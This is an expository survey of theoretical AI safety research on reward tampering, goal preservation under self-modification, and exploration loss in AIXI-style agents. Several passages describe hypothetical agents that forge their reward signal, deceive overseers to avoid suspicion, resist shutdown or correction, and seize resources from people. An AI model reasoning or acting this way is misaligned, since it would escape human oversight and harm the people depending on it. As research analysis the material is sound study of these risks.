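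The main example avoids the problem of choosing a good reward by assuming a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1, which correctly reports how good the world is. A camera points at the box, a program reads the digits in the image, and the agent receives the result as its reward. Nobody can give the agent a complete model of the real world, so it has to learn how its actions affect the reward.

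At least two explanations fit everything the agent has experienced. Its reward could be the number on the box (the *distal* model) or the number that the camera records (the *proximal* model). An agent that maximises reward under the distal model will try to improve the world, whereas under the proximal model it only needs to control what is in front of the camera.

As long as nothing has come between the box and the camera, both models give every past observation the same probability. By Bayes' rule, the observations then cancel out of the odds:

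P(proximal | history) / P(distal | history) = P(proximal) / P(distal)

The agent would be exactly as unsure after ten years of reliable service as it was on its first day. The same ambiguity would remain if the camera pointed at something other than a magic box, such as economic statistics or a person's report of how satisfied they are.

An interviewer asked why people couldn't simply tell the agent to make the world better. Cohen replied that nobody has convincingly shown how to turn a sentence like that into a rule for choosing actions, though he did not call it impossible. Until someone does, the agent can learn its goal only through a physical process such as the camera.

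### Whether the agent would consider the proximal model

The argument assumes that a sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person. Cohen imagines an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it has to use the first few attempts at each game to learn what scores points and the rest to score them.

Cohen accepts the objection that a program can play well without thinking about where its points come from, but only for narrow tasks. He argues that much economically valuable work is different, because the worker has to discover on the job what counts as success. The interviewers also raised a deeper objection, that training may select agents by their reward, as a breeder selects dogs, without producing agents that want reward. Cohen answered that an agent is unlikely to become far better than any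 person at getting reward without trying to get it. The video games don't settle this dispute about what training produces.

The next assumption is that the agent doesn't start with a very large bias against the proximal model, since considering the model is not enough if the agent thinks it absurdly unlikely. Cohen acknowledges that chess is a counterexample, because "I get reward when I win" is a much simpler theory than one that includes a planet, a computer that simulates chess, and a memory cell that records the winner. AIXI halves the weight of a theory for each extra bit in its description, so if the proximal model took 20 more bits to describe, the odds against it would start at about a million to one. Ordinary experience would never change those odds.

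Cohen replies that an agent working in the real world has to understand cameras and computers anyway, so the proximal model adds little to what the agent already represents. This is plausible for a general assistant. For agents between a general assistant and a chess program, how much the model adds depends on how each agent represents its surroundings, and the argument gives no way to calculate it.

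One interviewer suggested removing the ambiguity during training. The designers could show the camera false numbers and press a button to tell the agent that these rewards don't count. But the agent could then adopt a slightly longer proximal model, in which its reward is whatever the camera sees while nobody is pressing the button, and this model fits the training data as well as the distal one. Cohen thought that enough such measures might make the proximal model too complicated for the agent to take seriously, and wanted researchers to look into it.

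### Whether it would run a test

An agent that finds both models plausible can test them by holding a piece of paper with a different number on it in front of the camera. Its reward will match the number on the paper, because the reward comes through the camera. The agent will therefore conclude that the distal model is false, the conclusion its designers hoped to avoid. Cohen and colleagues add that no observation can refute the idea that the designers were satisfied by "the sending of the reward itself".

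Whether the test is worth running depends on two more assumptions: the agent understands the value of information and plans accordingly, and the test is cheap. Suppose the household robot earns 0.8 a minute by honest work and could earn 1 by tampering, if the proximal model is right. The test costs it at most one minute's reward. If q is its credence in the proximal model and N the number of minutes it cares about, and it doesn't discount later rewards, the test pays when

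q × 0.2 × N > 1

If q is 1%, N must be more than 500 minutes, or a little over eight hours. With the 20-bit handicap from the chess example, N must be more than about ten years. A robot that cared only about the next hour would need a credence q above 8% to try.

Cohen agrees that the argument can fail for short-sighted agents in this way, because an experiment takes up a larger share of the time they care about. He also designed the pessimistic agent that sees little value in experiments with wireheading, which shows that an advanced agent need not plan as the argument assumes. He claims that ordinary progress in reinforcement learning will probably produce agents that do plan this way, unless someone deliberately builds them otherwise. A chess program with some 20 legal moves might find no way to test anything outside the game, but Cohen expects an agent with a wide choice of actions in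 the real world to find an experiment it can run while giving up little reward.

### Guarding the signal

The robot in this example could hold up a piece of paper with a 1 on it. In the interview, Hear This Idea's hosts asked why it would do anything more drastic if it could seal off its surroundings or alter its own memory so that the reward always read as the maximum. Cohen answered that people would notice and switch it off. Either trick keeps the reward high for long only if the agent also stops people from interfering.

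The agent also never reaches a point where its reward is safe enough, because something, such as a comet, might still hit the camera. If more protection would raise the probability of maximum reward over the next million years from 1 − 10⁻⁶ to 1 − 10⁻⁷, an agent with no other goal will add it. People treat spending energy as a downside, but Cohen said it was unclear how to build that attitude into an agent.

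This step requires that some sequence of actions would give the agent lasting control, which Cohen thinks is likely if the agent has enough kinds of action available. The agent would also have to weigh the risk of failure. If failure means being switched off and honest work earns 0.8 of the maximum reward, a far-sighted agent gains by making the attempt only if it rates its chance of success above 80%. It might wait until it was more confident, if waiting didn't make success less likely.

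The last assumption is that a sufficiently advanced agent can beat a less capable opponent in any game that can be won. Here the agent and people compete for resources, because the agent wants all available energy to protect its reward and people need some of it to grow food. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* reports the conclusion that such an agent would leave people no energy for needs such as growing food.

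People might try to prevent this by setting other advanced agents to watch the first. Cohen thinks the watchers would have the same weakness, since each would also gain from controlling its own reward. The strongest agent could offer to build a helper that secures maximum reward for all of them, and they would have no reason to refuse. The hosts then proposed a pair of agents with opposite rewards, so that one gains only when the other loses. Cohen compared this to relying on two basketball players, shooting from opposite sides, to have their balls collide above the hoop every time, since one slip by either player would be enough to defeat the safeguard.

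The hosts also asked whether agents that were only somewhat advanced might cause smaller disasters for similar reasons. Cohen doubted it, because an agent that can't take over gets switched off as soon as it does anything that looks bad, so tampering is a poor way to earn reward in the long run. His argument holds only where people are watching, since an agent that could tamper without leaving a trace wouldn't need to take over. In the last row of the table above, an agent with γ = 0.9 earns more reward by tampering whenever its chance of being switched off is below about 2.8% per step.

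## Agents that can rewrite their own goals

An agent with access to its own code can get a perfect score by editing its utility function, the rule that assigns a value to states or histories and that the agent uses to compare plans. This is more direct than holding a piece of paper in front of a camera. If the new rule gives everything the maximum value, the agent's score will be perfect whatever happens afterward.

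*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with an agent that plays chess through a text interface. The agent submits strings such as "Knight F3" and receives a description of the game and a reward between 0 and 1, which serves as its utility. It then finds a bug that lets it submit a certain command in place of a move and replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Submitting the command would let the agent score perfectly without winning another game, as long as nobody changed the function back. But it isn't obvious that the agent would do so.

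### The argument for keeping one's goals

Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that advanced AI systems will generally protect their utility functions from modification. *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk on the paper, gives the example of a malicious arsonist who changes a book-loving agent's goal to burning books. After the change, the agent would think burning books an excellent use of its time. Before the change, it still loves books and would consider a future of burning them about as bad as possible, so it will refuse if it has the choice. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, argued that a chess robot would resist even the mild addition of a goal to play checkers, since it would then play less chess.

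By the same reasoning, the chess agent should leave the command alone. An agent that values every outcome equally has no reason to look for good moves, so it will win fewer games.

Omohundro did not think that locking an agent out of its own code would give the same protection. If a modification serves the agent's goals, the agent has a reason to get around the lock. An agent given an aversion to changing its own code might build another agent to run the changed version. The protection therefore has to come from how the agent values the modification.

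The argument assumes that the agent has a utility function to protect. Omohundro expected AI systems to acquire one because inconsistent preferences waste resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles forever. *AI prediction case study 5*, a critique of Omohundro's paper, accepts that such an agent will lose resources in certain circumstances, but objects that the underlying theorem does not directly imply his conclusion.

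In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue that being rational about means doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. It requires the agent to pursue the goals it has, and an agent that has dropped a goal no longer has that goal to pursue. One reply on LessWrong's page about the paper is that people will probably build AI systems that score all future states by the system's present values, because humans are roughly like that. Such a system would count the loss of a goal against dropping it while it was still deciding. The reply identifies a design choice that determines whether an agent preserves its goals, but it doesn't show that rationality requires the agent to do so.

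### Three ways to value the future

Everitt, Filan and colleagues formally modeled an agent's choice to change its own goals. In their model, every action has two parts, an ordinary action in the world and a choice of the utility function for the next step. A second version lets the agent choose its next policy instead. Both versions exaggerate the agent's powers by letting it make any modification at any time. Ordinary learning doesn't count as modification here, because a standard learning program follows one fixed rule for turning its whole history into actions, even if its response to a given situation changes.

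Two things determine what the agent will do with these powers. One is whether it scores a future step with the utility function it has now or with the one it will have then. The other is whether it foresees that a modified agent will act differently. Let hₖ be the history of the world up to step k, leaving out any modifications, and let uₜ be the utility function at the present step, t. Everitt, Filan and colleagues define three kinds of agent by the sum whose expected value each one maximises:

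| Agent | Sum over all steps k from t onwards | Policy assumed to choose later actions |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | γᵏ⁻ᵗ uₖ₊₁(hₖ) | The present one |
| Ignorant | γᵏ⁻ᵗ uₜ(hₖ) | The present one |
| Realistic | γᵏ⁻ᵗ uₜ(hₖ) | Whichever one will then be in force |

The *hedonistic* agent scores each outcome with the utility function it will have by then. The *ignorant* agent uses its current utility function but predicts the future as if modifying itself would not change its later behaviour. The *realistic* agent also uses its current utility function, but it predicts what the modified agent would do.

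Suppose that the chess agent has a discount factor γ of 0.9 and earns an average of 0.6 per step by playing well. On one move only, it can choose between three options:

- It can play a good move and change nothing.
- It can play the same good move and set its utility function to 1 for every history. The later agent will then choose moves at random and earn 0.1 per step.
- It can submit a string that earns 0.7 at once but corrupts the program that picks its moves. Every later move will be illegal and earn nothing.

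The agents value these options as follows:

| Agent | Play on | Rewrite the utility function | Corrupt the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | **10** | 6.1 |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | **6.1** |
| Realistic | **6** | 1.5 | 0.7 |

Playing on is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 to all three agents. The hedonistic agent expects a utility of 1 at every step after the rewrite, which adds up to 10. The ignorant agent expects the rewrite to make no difference, because it still counts reward and wrongly assumes it will go on playing well. It makes the same mistake about the corrupting string, so it values the string at 0.7 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.1, which is 0.1 more than playing on. Only the realistic agent sees that the rewrite is worth 0.6 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.5 and the string 0.7.

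The bottom row also shows what each choice would give a designer who wanted good chess. Everitt, Filan and colleagues call it "nearly tautological" that realistic agents perform well, because the realistic agent maximises the same quantity they use to measure performance.

### What the theorems establish

For the hedonistic agent, setting its utility function to a constant 1 is optimal after any history, because this gives the highest possible value, 1/(1 − γ). Afterwards, the agent might act only to survive and keep receiving maximum utility, which could make it difficult to stop, or it might be indifferent to being switched off. Everitt, Filan and colleagues leave open which conditions lead to which result.

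The ignorant agent assigns the same value to any two self-modifications that accompany the same action in the world, so it has no incentive either to damage itself or to avoid doing so.

The main theorem concerns the realistic agent. If its first policy, π₁, is optimal by the realistic measure, then at every later step

Q₁(h, πₜ(h)) = Q₁(h, π₁(h))

Here h is the history so far, πₜ is the agent's policy at step t, and Q₁ is the value of an action under the *original* utility function. The agent's next action is as good under the original utility function as the one its first policy would have chosen, however many times the agent has rewritten itself.

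The proof is by induction. Suppose the agent has acted optimally so far and is considering a new policy that would respond badly to some possible observation. The agent gives every observation a probability above zero, so adopting the new policy has a lower expected value than keeping the old one, and an optimal agent won't choose it. The next policy is therefore also optimal, and the same reasoning applies to each one after that. The theorem covers every optimal policy, including those that break ties arbitrarily, whereas an earlier result by Hibbard showed only that *some* optimal policy leaves the agent unmodified.

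The guarantee requires a condition called *modification independence*, which means that neither the agent's utility nor its predictions about the world may depend on the modifications themselves. The designers don't have to make the utility function punish self-modification. This helps because a blanket punishment would also discourage harmless changes, such as a faster way of computing the same moves. But the agent must know what each action would do to its own program. Everitt, Filan and colleagues consider it an important next step to have the agent learn these effects instead. The guarantee also covers only histories that the agent can reach by following its own policies, so a modified policy might act badly in other situations.

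The theorem implies that a realistic agent will preserve its original utility function whether or not that function is a good one. If the designers made a mistake in it, the agent will resist their attempts to correct the mistake. If they intended the function to improve as the agent learned about their wishes, the agent will have a reason to modify itself to stop learning. It may also remove any exploration that lowers its expected utility.

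### The Gödel machine

The idea of judging a new goal by the old one is older than these theorems. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a theoretical program that can rewrite any part of its own code. One part of the program deals with the outside world. Another searches for proofs about the program itself, starting from axioms that describe the hardware, the initial code, the environment and the utility function. The machine carries out a rewrite only after proving that

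utility of rewriting now > utility of leaving the code as it is

If the machine leaves its code as it is, it keeps searching, so the right-hand side accounts for every better rewrite it might find later. The machine therefore doesn't adopt the first small improvement when waiting would be better. If the axioms are consistent, a rewrite that passes the test has a higher utility than waiting for an alternative.

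The machine may even replace its utility function, but only if it can prove that the new one is better according to the old one. The proof must cover all the further rewrites that the change would lead to. Like the realistic agent, a Gödel machine therefore judges changes by its present utility function and takes their future effects into account. However, it must pass up any improvement that it can't prove. Some true statements have no proof in its system, and other proofs would take too long to find.

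The test protects the machine's goal but not its intelligence. Schmidhuber gave the example of a task in which the machine gets the most reward by repeating one "pleasure center-activating action" as fast as possible, forever. It might delete most of its slower software, including the part that searches for proofs. LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit* describes a related thought experiment by Orseau and Ring, in which an agent is offered an extremely high reward for making itself unable to do anything afterwards except some default action. A utility maximiser accepts, and can no longer do anything about it if it was wrong about the offer.

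### Scoring plans with the present reward function

In their later work on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues traced this remedy to Schmidhuber and applied it to agents whose reward function can change while they run. They call it *current-RF optimization*, where RF stands for "reward function". At step k, the agent predicts the states that a plan would lead to and scores all of them with the settings it has now, Θₖ:

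ordinary agent: R(Sₖ₊₁; Θₖ₊₁) + R(Sₖ₊₂; Θₖ₊₂) + …

current-RF agent: R(Sₖ₊₁; Θₖ) + R(Sₖ₊₂; Θₖ) + …

The ordinary agent resembles the hedonistic one because it can raise its total by changing the later settings. The current-RF agent can't do this because Θₖ is already fixed when it acts at step k, and a later reward function that assigns higher rewards adds nothing to the second sum.

The settings may still change, and the agent will then start planning by a new standard. It might spend several steps pushing rocks into the goal area and the next several pushing them out again. Everitt and colleagues distinguish two ways of handling this *time-inconsistency* (TI).

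A *TI-considering* agent, which is the same as the realistic agent described earlier, takes future changes to its goal into account. It predicts that its later actions will serve whatever reward function it has by then, but it scores the results with its present one. It works backwards, finding what it would do at the last step under each possible setting of the reward function, then at the step before, and so on.

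A *TI-ignoring* agent plans as if its current reward function will govern all its later actions, even though it will switch to the new function whenever the function changes. The idea comes from Orseau and Armstrong's work on agents that people can safely interrupt.

The two agents behave differently on the board with rocks and diamonds, where the reward function starts out reversed and the user corrects it if the agent steps on the user's tile. The TI-considering agent predicts that after a correction it would bring in the diamond and keep the rocks out. Under its current reward function, that outcome is worth −1 per step, while two rocks are worth 2. It therefore walks around the user, leaves the two parameter tiles alone and gathers rocks. The TI-ignoring agent expects to keep gathering rocks whether or not it meets the user, so it has no reason to avoid the user. It steps on the user's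 tile, receives the correction and gathers diamonds, as the designer intended.

Unlike an ordinary reward maximiser, neither agent visits the parameter tiles. But the TI-considering agent walks around the user, which breaks one of the user's conditions. Under Everitt and colleagues' definition, keeping its reward function unchanged in this way counts as tampering with it.

The TI-ignoring agent succeeds partly because of where the user's tile is. The agent has no reason to influence its reward function, so it won't avoid a correction, but it also won't go out of its way to get one or to protect the function from accidents. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the choice between the two designs depends on whether protection from accidents matters more than the user's ability to make changes.

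The TI-ignoring agent has the same formula as the ignorant chess agent. Both use their present function and assume they will keep their present policy. This looked like a defect in 2016 but later became a way to make an agent accept correction. The newer design limits the danger because the agent ignores only changes to its reward function, so it can still predict that a fall would break its arm.

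Some existing learning methods may already determine whether an agent takes changes to its goals into account. Q-learning estimates an action's value by assuming that the agent will then take the actions it currently rates highest, whereas SARSA uses the actions the agent actually takes next. Everitt and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that Q-learning may ignore changes of goal, while some variants of SARSA may account for them. A designer who chooses an algorithm for other reasons could therefore accidentally determine how the agent responds to correction.

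### Where the protection fails

Everitt and colleagues replaced modification independence with the assumptions that the reward function is *private*, *uninformative* and *state-based*. If all three hold, the only reason a TI-considering agent can have to influence its reward function is to preserve it. A TI-ignoring agent has no reason to influence its reward function if the function is private and state-based, whether or not it is uninformative.

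A reward function is private if it affects the world only through the agent's actions. It stops being private when others can inspect it and respond to what they find. Omohundro credited Carl Shulman with the example of an agent that makes itself want retribution, even when retaliating would harm it, and then reveals this to its rivals. If they believe it, they will leave the agent alone, which serves its original goals. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* by Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018) describes a more cooperative case, in which an agent changes its goals so that it always honours contracts and others become more willing to deal with it. Häggström (2020) announced a paper on such strategic reasons for an AI to modify its utility function, written with the economist James Miller and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Designers could create the same problem if they regularly read an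 agent's reward function and switch off any agent whose function looks wrong, because the agent would then have a reason to make its function look acceptable.

A reward function is uninformative if its settings reveal nothing about how the world will behave. Suppose the household robot's owner corrects the code within minutes when at home and within hours when away. The robot could alter its points per gram just to find out whether the owner is home. The altered function is no better by the robot's present standard, but the information might help it plan its vacuuming. A TI-considering agent therefore has a reason to tamper, but a TI-ignoring agent does not, because it plans as if it will never observe its later reward functions.

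The last assumption is that the reward at each step depends on the state of the world and not on the reward function's own settings at that step. Omohundro offered a deliberately odd exception, a utility function equal to the total time that the utility function stored inside the agent is set to zero. The best way for the agent to maximise this function is to overwrite it with zero. He thought nobody was likely to want such a system. Everitt and colleagues take all three assumptions seriously as sources of failure. They expect the assumptions to hold only partly in many settings, so designers will have to judge each case separately.

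Even when all three hold, they protect the reward function but not its inputs. Ring and Orseau point out in a footnote that being a Gödel machine would not stop their reward maximiser from using the delusion box. The utility function that Schmidhuber gives as typical is the expected sum of the machine's future reward inputs. Forged inputs increase this sum as much as genuine ones do, so the machine can approve the forgery without changing its goal. Everitt, Filan and colleagues give the same warning about their chess agent. If it is realistic, it will refuse the command that makes its utility function return 1, but it might still reprogram the chessboard to send a high reward when it loses.

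## Why an agent that controls its reward stops exploring

A chess agent whose board gives it the maximum reward after every game has no reason to try a new opening. The opening might be stronger than its usual ones, but playing it could never earn the agent more reward. The same is true of any agent that already receives the maximum reward, expects to keep receiving it, and explores only to get more.

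### What a trial is worth

Information is worth something to a reward maximiser only if it could change the agent's later actions and raise its later reward.

Suppose the household robot has never entered the bedroom, which pays p points per step. The robot considers every value of p between 0 and 1 equally likely, and one step in the bedroom would reveal p exactly. It also knows that the hall pays k per step, where k is at least 0.5. The bedroom pays 0.5 on average, so a trial costs k − 0.5. If p turns out to be lower than k, the robot goes back to the hall and gains nothing from the trial. If p is higher, the robot stays in the bedroom and gains p − k at every later step. The chance of this is 1 − k, and the average gain is then half of 1 − k, so the expected gain per later step is

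(1 − k)²/2

| Known reward per step, k | Average cost of a trial | Average gain per later step | Later steps needed to recover the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.005 | 80 |
| 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.00005 | 9,800 |
| 1 (tampered) | 0.5 | 0 | Never |

Raising the known reward from 0.6 to 0.9 quadruples the reward the robot expects to lose during a trial of the bedroom and cuts the expected gain to a sixteenth of what it was. At 0.99, only a very patient robot would try the bedroom. At 1, patience makes no difference, because the bedroom can't give more reward than the robot already gets.

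With a discount factor γ, a trial pays when

γ/(1 − γ) × (1 − k)²/2 > k − 0.5

A robot with γ at 0.9 stops trying the bedroom once the reward in the hall exceeds about 0.76. This threshold is about 0.91 with γ at 0.99 and about 0.97 with γ at 0.999. As γ rises toward 1, the threshold approaches 1 but never reaches it.

Tannira and Bettencourt (2026), in *Why wait?*, derive a similar rule for an agent choosing between a safe option that pays F per step and a risky one. The risky option always pays 1 if it is good and 0 if it is bad, and the agent gives it a probability ψ of being good. One trial settles the question. The agent should make the trial if

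F < ψ/(1 − γ + γψ)

The right-hand side is the *Gittins index*, the safe payoff at which the agent would be indifferent between taking the safe option and trying the uncertain one. If ψ is 0.1 and γ is 0.9, the index is about 0.53, so the agent should give up a guaranteed 0.5 to try something that pays 0.1 on average. If γ is 0.99, the index rises to about 0.92. Tannira and Bettencourt say that a perfectly patient agent always explores, but they assume that the safe option pays less than 1. The expected gain from a trial is ψ(1 − F) per later step, which is zero when the safe payoff F is 1.

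The bottom row of the table assumes that the robot has to stop tampering to make the trial, for example by lifting its arm off the scale. With a delusion box, it could visit the bedroom while the box kept outputting 1. The trial wouldn't change its reward, so the robot would be indifferent. Tampering therefore removes the agent's reason to explore but doesn't always give it a reason to avoid exploring. If visiting the bedroom even slightly risked disrupting the forged signal, the robot would stay away.

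### The survival agent

An agent can expect maximum reward only while it keeps running. In the first part of their paper, Ring and Orseau assume that nothing can harm the agent, so it risks nothing by using the delusion box. They then drop this assumption by putting the agent's code inside its environment, which can read and overwrite it. An outside computer of unlimited speed runs whatever code is there.

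Ring and Orseau also introduce a *survival agent*, whose utility is 1 when its code matches the original and 0 otherwise. Exploration is of some use to this agent, because understanding its surroundings helps it avoid dangers. But they argue that in some environments it will stop exploring permanently. In their example, action 1 leaves the agent's code alone, while action 0 deletes it for one step and then restores it. Once the agent considers this rule probable enough, it never takes action 0 again. If action 0 later starts to do something different, the agent will never find out, even if the action has become its only protection against a new threat.

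Whether the agent explores depends on the value of the information it would gain. Action 1 already gives the agent a utility of 1 at every step, so trying action 0 could help only if action 1 were going to fail.

Ring and Orseau next argue that a reward maximiser with a delusion box can behave exactly like the survival agent. They make three assumptions:

- The agent's code has only two possible forms, the original and a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and makes the box report zero.
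- The box can forge the reward and still pass on everything else, including information about the true reward.
- The agent already knows exactly how its environment works.

An agent with its original code will set the box to report 1. If the environment replaces the agent with the simpleton, the reward drops to 0. The reward is therefore 1 exactly when the code is intact, and so is the survival agent's utility. Both agents look equally far ahead, so the same behaviour is best for both.

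The argument depends heavily on the first assumption. If the environment could also install a slightly different program that still forged a reward of 1, the survival agent would resist the change, but the reward maximiser would not.

The third assumption leaves a gap in the argument about exploration. An agent that knows exactly how its environment works has nothing to explore, whereas the survival agent that gives up action 0 is still learning. The conclusion that a learning reward maximiser with a delusion box would stop exploring in the same way assumes that it comes to behave like the all-knowing version. Ring and Orseau consider this reasonable and expect the two to be identical in the limit, but they don't prove it.

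### What the agent still investigates

A robot that has forged its reward signal still has reason to study anything that might end the forgery, so it would try to learn when the owner comes home, how long its battery will last and who repairs the scale. It would have no reason to learn where the dust is unless a dirty floor would lead the owner to inspect the scale. In that case, it might vacuum just enough to prevent the inspection.

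This kind of research can be very valuable. Suppose the forged signal has a 1% chance at each step of failing permanently and leaving the robot with no reward. With γ at 0.99, this risk cuts the robot's expected return from 100 to about 50. An investigation that found and removed the cause would be worthwhile even if the robot had to go without reward for 34 steps.

An agent can also become interested in security before it tampers with its reward. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that the possibility of tampering later would give a reward-maximising agent a strong reason to preserve itself and to deceive people. Until then, it might pursue ordinary reward only to avoid suspicion. Such an agent could explore a great deal, but mainly to learn how to gain lasting control of its reward signal.

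Ring and Orseau's other agents face the same danger but respond to it differently. The goal-seeker might first look for a safe place to use the box, by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating. The prediction-seeker has a harder choice, because it needs information to survive but every surprise lowers its utility. An agent that values knowledge also has to protect its code, but it still has to learn something to be satisfied.

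So an agent that controls its reward suffers *exploration loss*, which here means that it stops taking actions that would teach it something new about the task. It may keep learning about everything else that affects its reward signal.

### Ideal agents that stop without tampering

An agent can stop exploring without tampering with its reward. The ideal agent AIXI, for example, places no separate value on novelty. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) explains that AIXI explores only where it expects the knowledge to be useful and "naturally stops exploring" once it is certain enough. This can do harm because AIXI doesn't always become certain of the right things before it stops.

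Hutter, who devised AIXI, conjectured that it would be *weakly asymptotically optimal* in every computable environment, meaning that the average gap between the agent's expected future reward and the best it could achieve from its current position shrinks to zero. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) recounts that Orseau disproved the conjecture in 2010, for AIXI and for every other Bayesian agent with a fixed prior. The key step was showing that AIXI eventually stops exploring.

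Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, give a small example of how this happens. One action always pays 0.5. The other pays 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent starts with a 50% credence that the second action will never pay and a 25% credence that it pays from the beginning. With γ at 0.9, and with values scaled so that a constant reward of 1 is worth 1, trying the second action once at the start is worth

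0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875

which is more than the 0.5 from playing safe. But suppose the agent tries the second action at step 100 and gets nothing. Its credence that the action will ever pay is now only 1/103, and another trial is worth at most

(102/103) × 0.45 + 1/103 ≈ 0.455

This is less than 0.5, so the agent never tries the second action again. If that action starts to give twice the agent's present reward at step 150, the agent will never receive the larger reward, even though it reasoned correctly and nobody interfered with its reward.

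A bad prior can stop exploration from the start. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) construct a "dogmatic" prior that makes AIXI follow any computable habit, however poor, as long as the habit yields more than some small reward ε. The prior gives most of its weight to a world that behaves normally while the agent keeps to the habit but gives zero reward forever after the first departure. With ε at 0.1, the agent's credence in this world is about 91%, so the expected reward from departing is at most 0.1/1.1, or about 0.09, and a habit with an expected reward above 0.1 is better. Because the agent never departs from the habit, it never sees evidence against the punishment, and its credence stays at about 91%.

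Leike and Hutter deliberately chose a prior that causes this behaviour, so their result shows that the definition of AIXI allows it, but not that a typical agent would behave this way. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), concludes that an agent maximising expected reward explores too little for asymptotic optimality under any prior that gives every environment some weight. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) restates the problem and suggests adding a separate exploration component.

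Computable approximations of AIXI also stop exploring early. In *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017) tested two on a 10 × 10 maze with a hidden dispenser that gave 100 points with probability 0.75 at each step. Over 50 runs each, both had effectively stopped exploring by about step 150. One knew everything except the dispenser's location, so it was right to stay once it had found the dispenser. The other was also unsure of the maze's layout and the number of dispensers, and it explored more. In a 20 × 20 maze, an agent saw much of the board but settled for a poor dispenser and never found a better one. The agents planned only six steps ahead, which may partly explain these results.

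Under the conditions already given, tampering is therefore enough to end exploration, but exploration can also end without it. If the agent hasn't tampered, a fall in reward can restart exploration. A robot that has settled in the hall will try the bedroom when the hall runs out of dust and its reward falls. Even the agent with the dogmatic prior may abandon its habit once the habit's expected value falls below ε. But if the robot has forged its reward, the hall can run out of dust without causing the drop in reward that would send the robot elsewhere.

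### Rewards without a ceiling, and other exceptions

The argument depends on the reward having a maximum. Suppose instead that the bedroom's reward follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, so very high rewards are unlikely but there is no upper limit. If the robot already gets k per step by tampering, trying the bedroom once adds an average of e⁻ᵏ to its reward for each later step. This gain never reaches zero, but it shrinks quickly as k grows. When k is 10, the robot gives up an average of 9 during the trial and needs about 198,000 further steps to recover it.

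An agent with no upper limit on its reward might also look for ways to forge a larger number. If the software set the only limit on that number, as in the *AIXIjs* demo, a capable agent might try to get around it by adding memory, which would be exploration, but not of the task. Aslanides and colleagues note that an agent with unbounded utility may also have no optimal policy, because there may always be a better one.

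Imperfect control has a similar effect. A robot that can forge a reward of only 0.9 is in the second row of the table and should still try the bedroom if it expects to be working for more than 80 further steps. If the forged reward is 1 but the forgery might fail one day, knowing about the bedroom would be useful when it did, but the robot can usually wait until then to explore. It has a reason to explore in advance only if exploring will be harder later.

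Many practical learners explore because their algorithm makes them, whatever they expect to gain, but this helps with the task only if they still get accurate information about it. A robot that acts at random on 5% of its steps will sometimes take its arm off the scale and may enter the bedroom. But if another forgery keeps its reward at 1 in every room, and it learns only from reward, it will get no evidence that one room is dustier than another.

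### The danger of exploring enough

More exploration is not always better. Lattimore and Hutter point out that asymptotic optimality permits terrible mistakes. An agent that enters an inescapable "hell" counts as optimal afterwards, because no policy could do better from there.

*Strong* asymptotic optimality requires the gap between the agent's expected future reward and the best possible to shrink to zero, not just on average. In one world, a lever pays 0.5 when pushed up and nothing when pushed down. To be strongly optimal there, the agent must eventually stop making long runs of downward pushes. A second world is identical up to that point, but a long enough run of downward pushes would then unlock a reward of 1 forever. An agent that has stopped making such runs never discovers this reward. Lattimore and Hutter use this pair of worlds to prove that, for any computable discount function,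 no agent with a deterministic policy can be strongly optimal in every computable environment.

Agents with some randomness can do better. An agent using *Thompson sampling* draws a hypothesis about the world at random, in proportion to its credence in it, acts on it for a while and then draws again. Another agent, *Inq*, explores with a probability that depends on how much it expects to learn. Both explore less often over time but never stop. Thompson sampling is weakly asymptotically optimal, and Inq is strongly asymptotically optimal if it discounts future rewards by a constant factor at each step.

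Cohen and colleagues prove that if an agent is strongly asymptotically optimal and has no way to get almost perfect reward for ever in its environment, then any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible. "Inaccessible" means that, after some point, the agent never again has a recognisable opportunity to bring the event about with even a small fixed probability. A slightly weaker result holds for weakly optimal agents.

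The proof first shows that the agent must try everything. Suppose it has jumped off a cliff of some safe height ten times and never received any reward. Some computable world looks the same so far, but the eleventh jump there leads to maximum reward forever. If the agent never jumped again, it would permanently fall short of the best possible reward in that world, so it wouldn't be optimal in every computable environment. The same argument applies after every later jump, and to any other computable course of action.

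If some course of action has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent's chance of surviving 500 attempts is below 0.7%, and it approaches zero as the attempts continue. The agent can avoid destruction only if it stops having such opportunities. Cohen and colleagues call this *incapacitation*, because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose much of its ordinary power before it became unable to destroy itself. Since the alternatives are destruction and incapacitation, they think it "seems like reasonable behavior" for AIXI to stop exploring when the risk is no longer worth taking.

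The theorem covers agents that cannot rule out any computable world in advance. A robot with good prior knowledge could dismiss the idea that one more fall down the stairs will bring perfect reward, and could still explore the bedroom. But this is safe only if its prior knowledge is right, since the dogmatic agent is just as confident that leaving its habit will ruin it.

The condition about almost perfect reward, which Cohen and colleagues call the "No Heaven" assumption, links the theorem to tampering. They explain that an agent could stop exploring if it recognised that its designers had decided to give it nearly maximal reward for ever. An agent with secure control of its reward signal would be in a similar position, so the proof would no longer show that it must try everything. Thompson sampling and Inq would still try everything, with the same dangers, because their exploration depends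 on what they don't yet know and not on how much reward they are missing.

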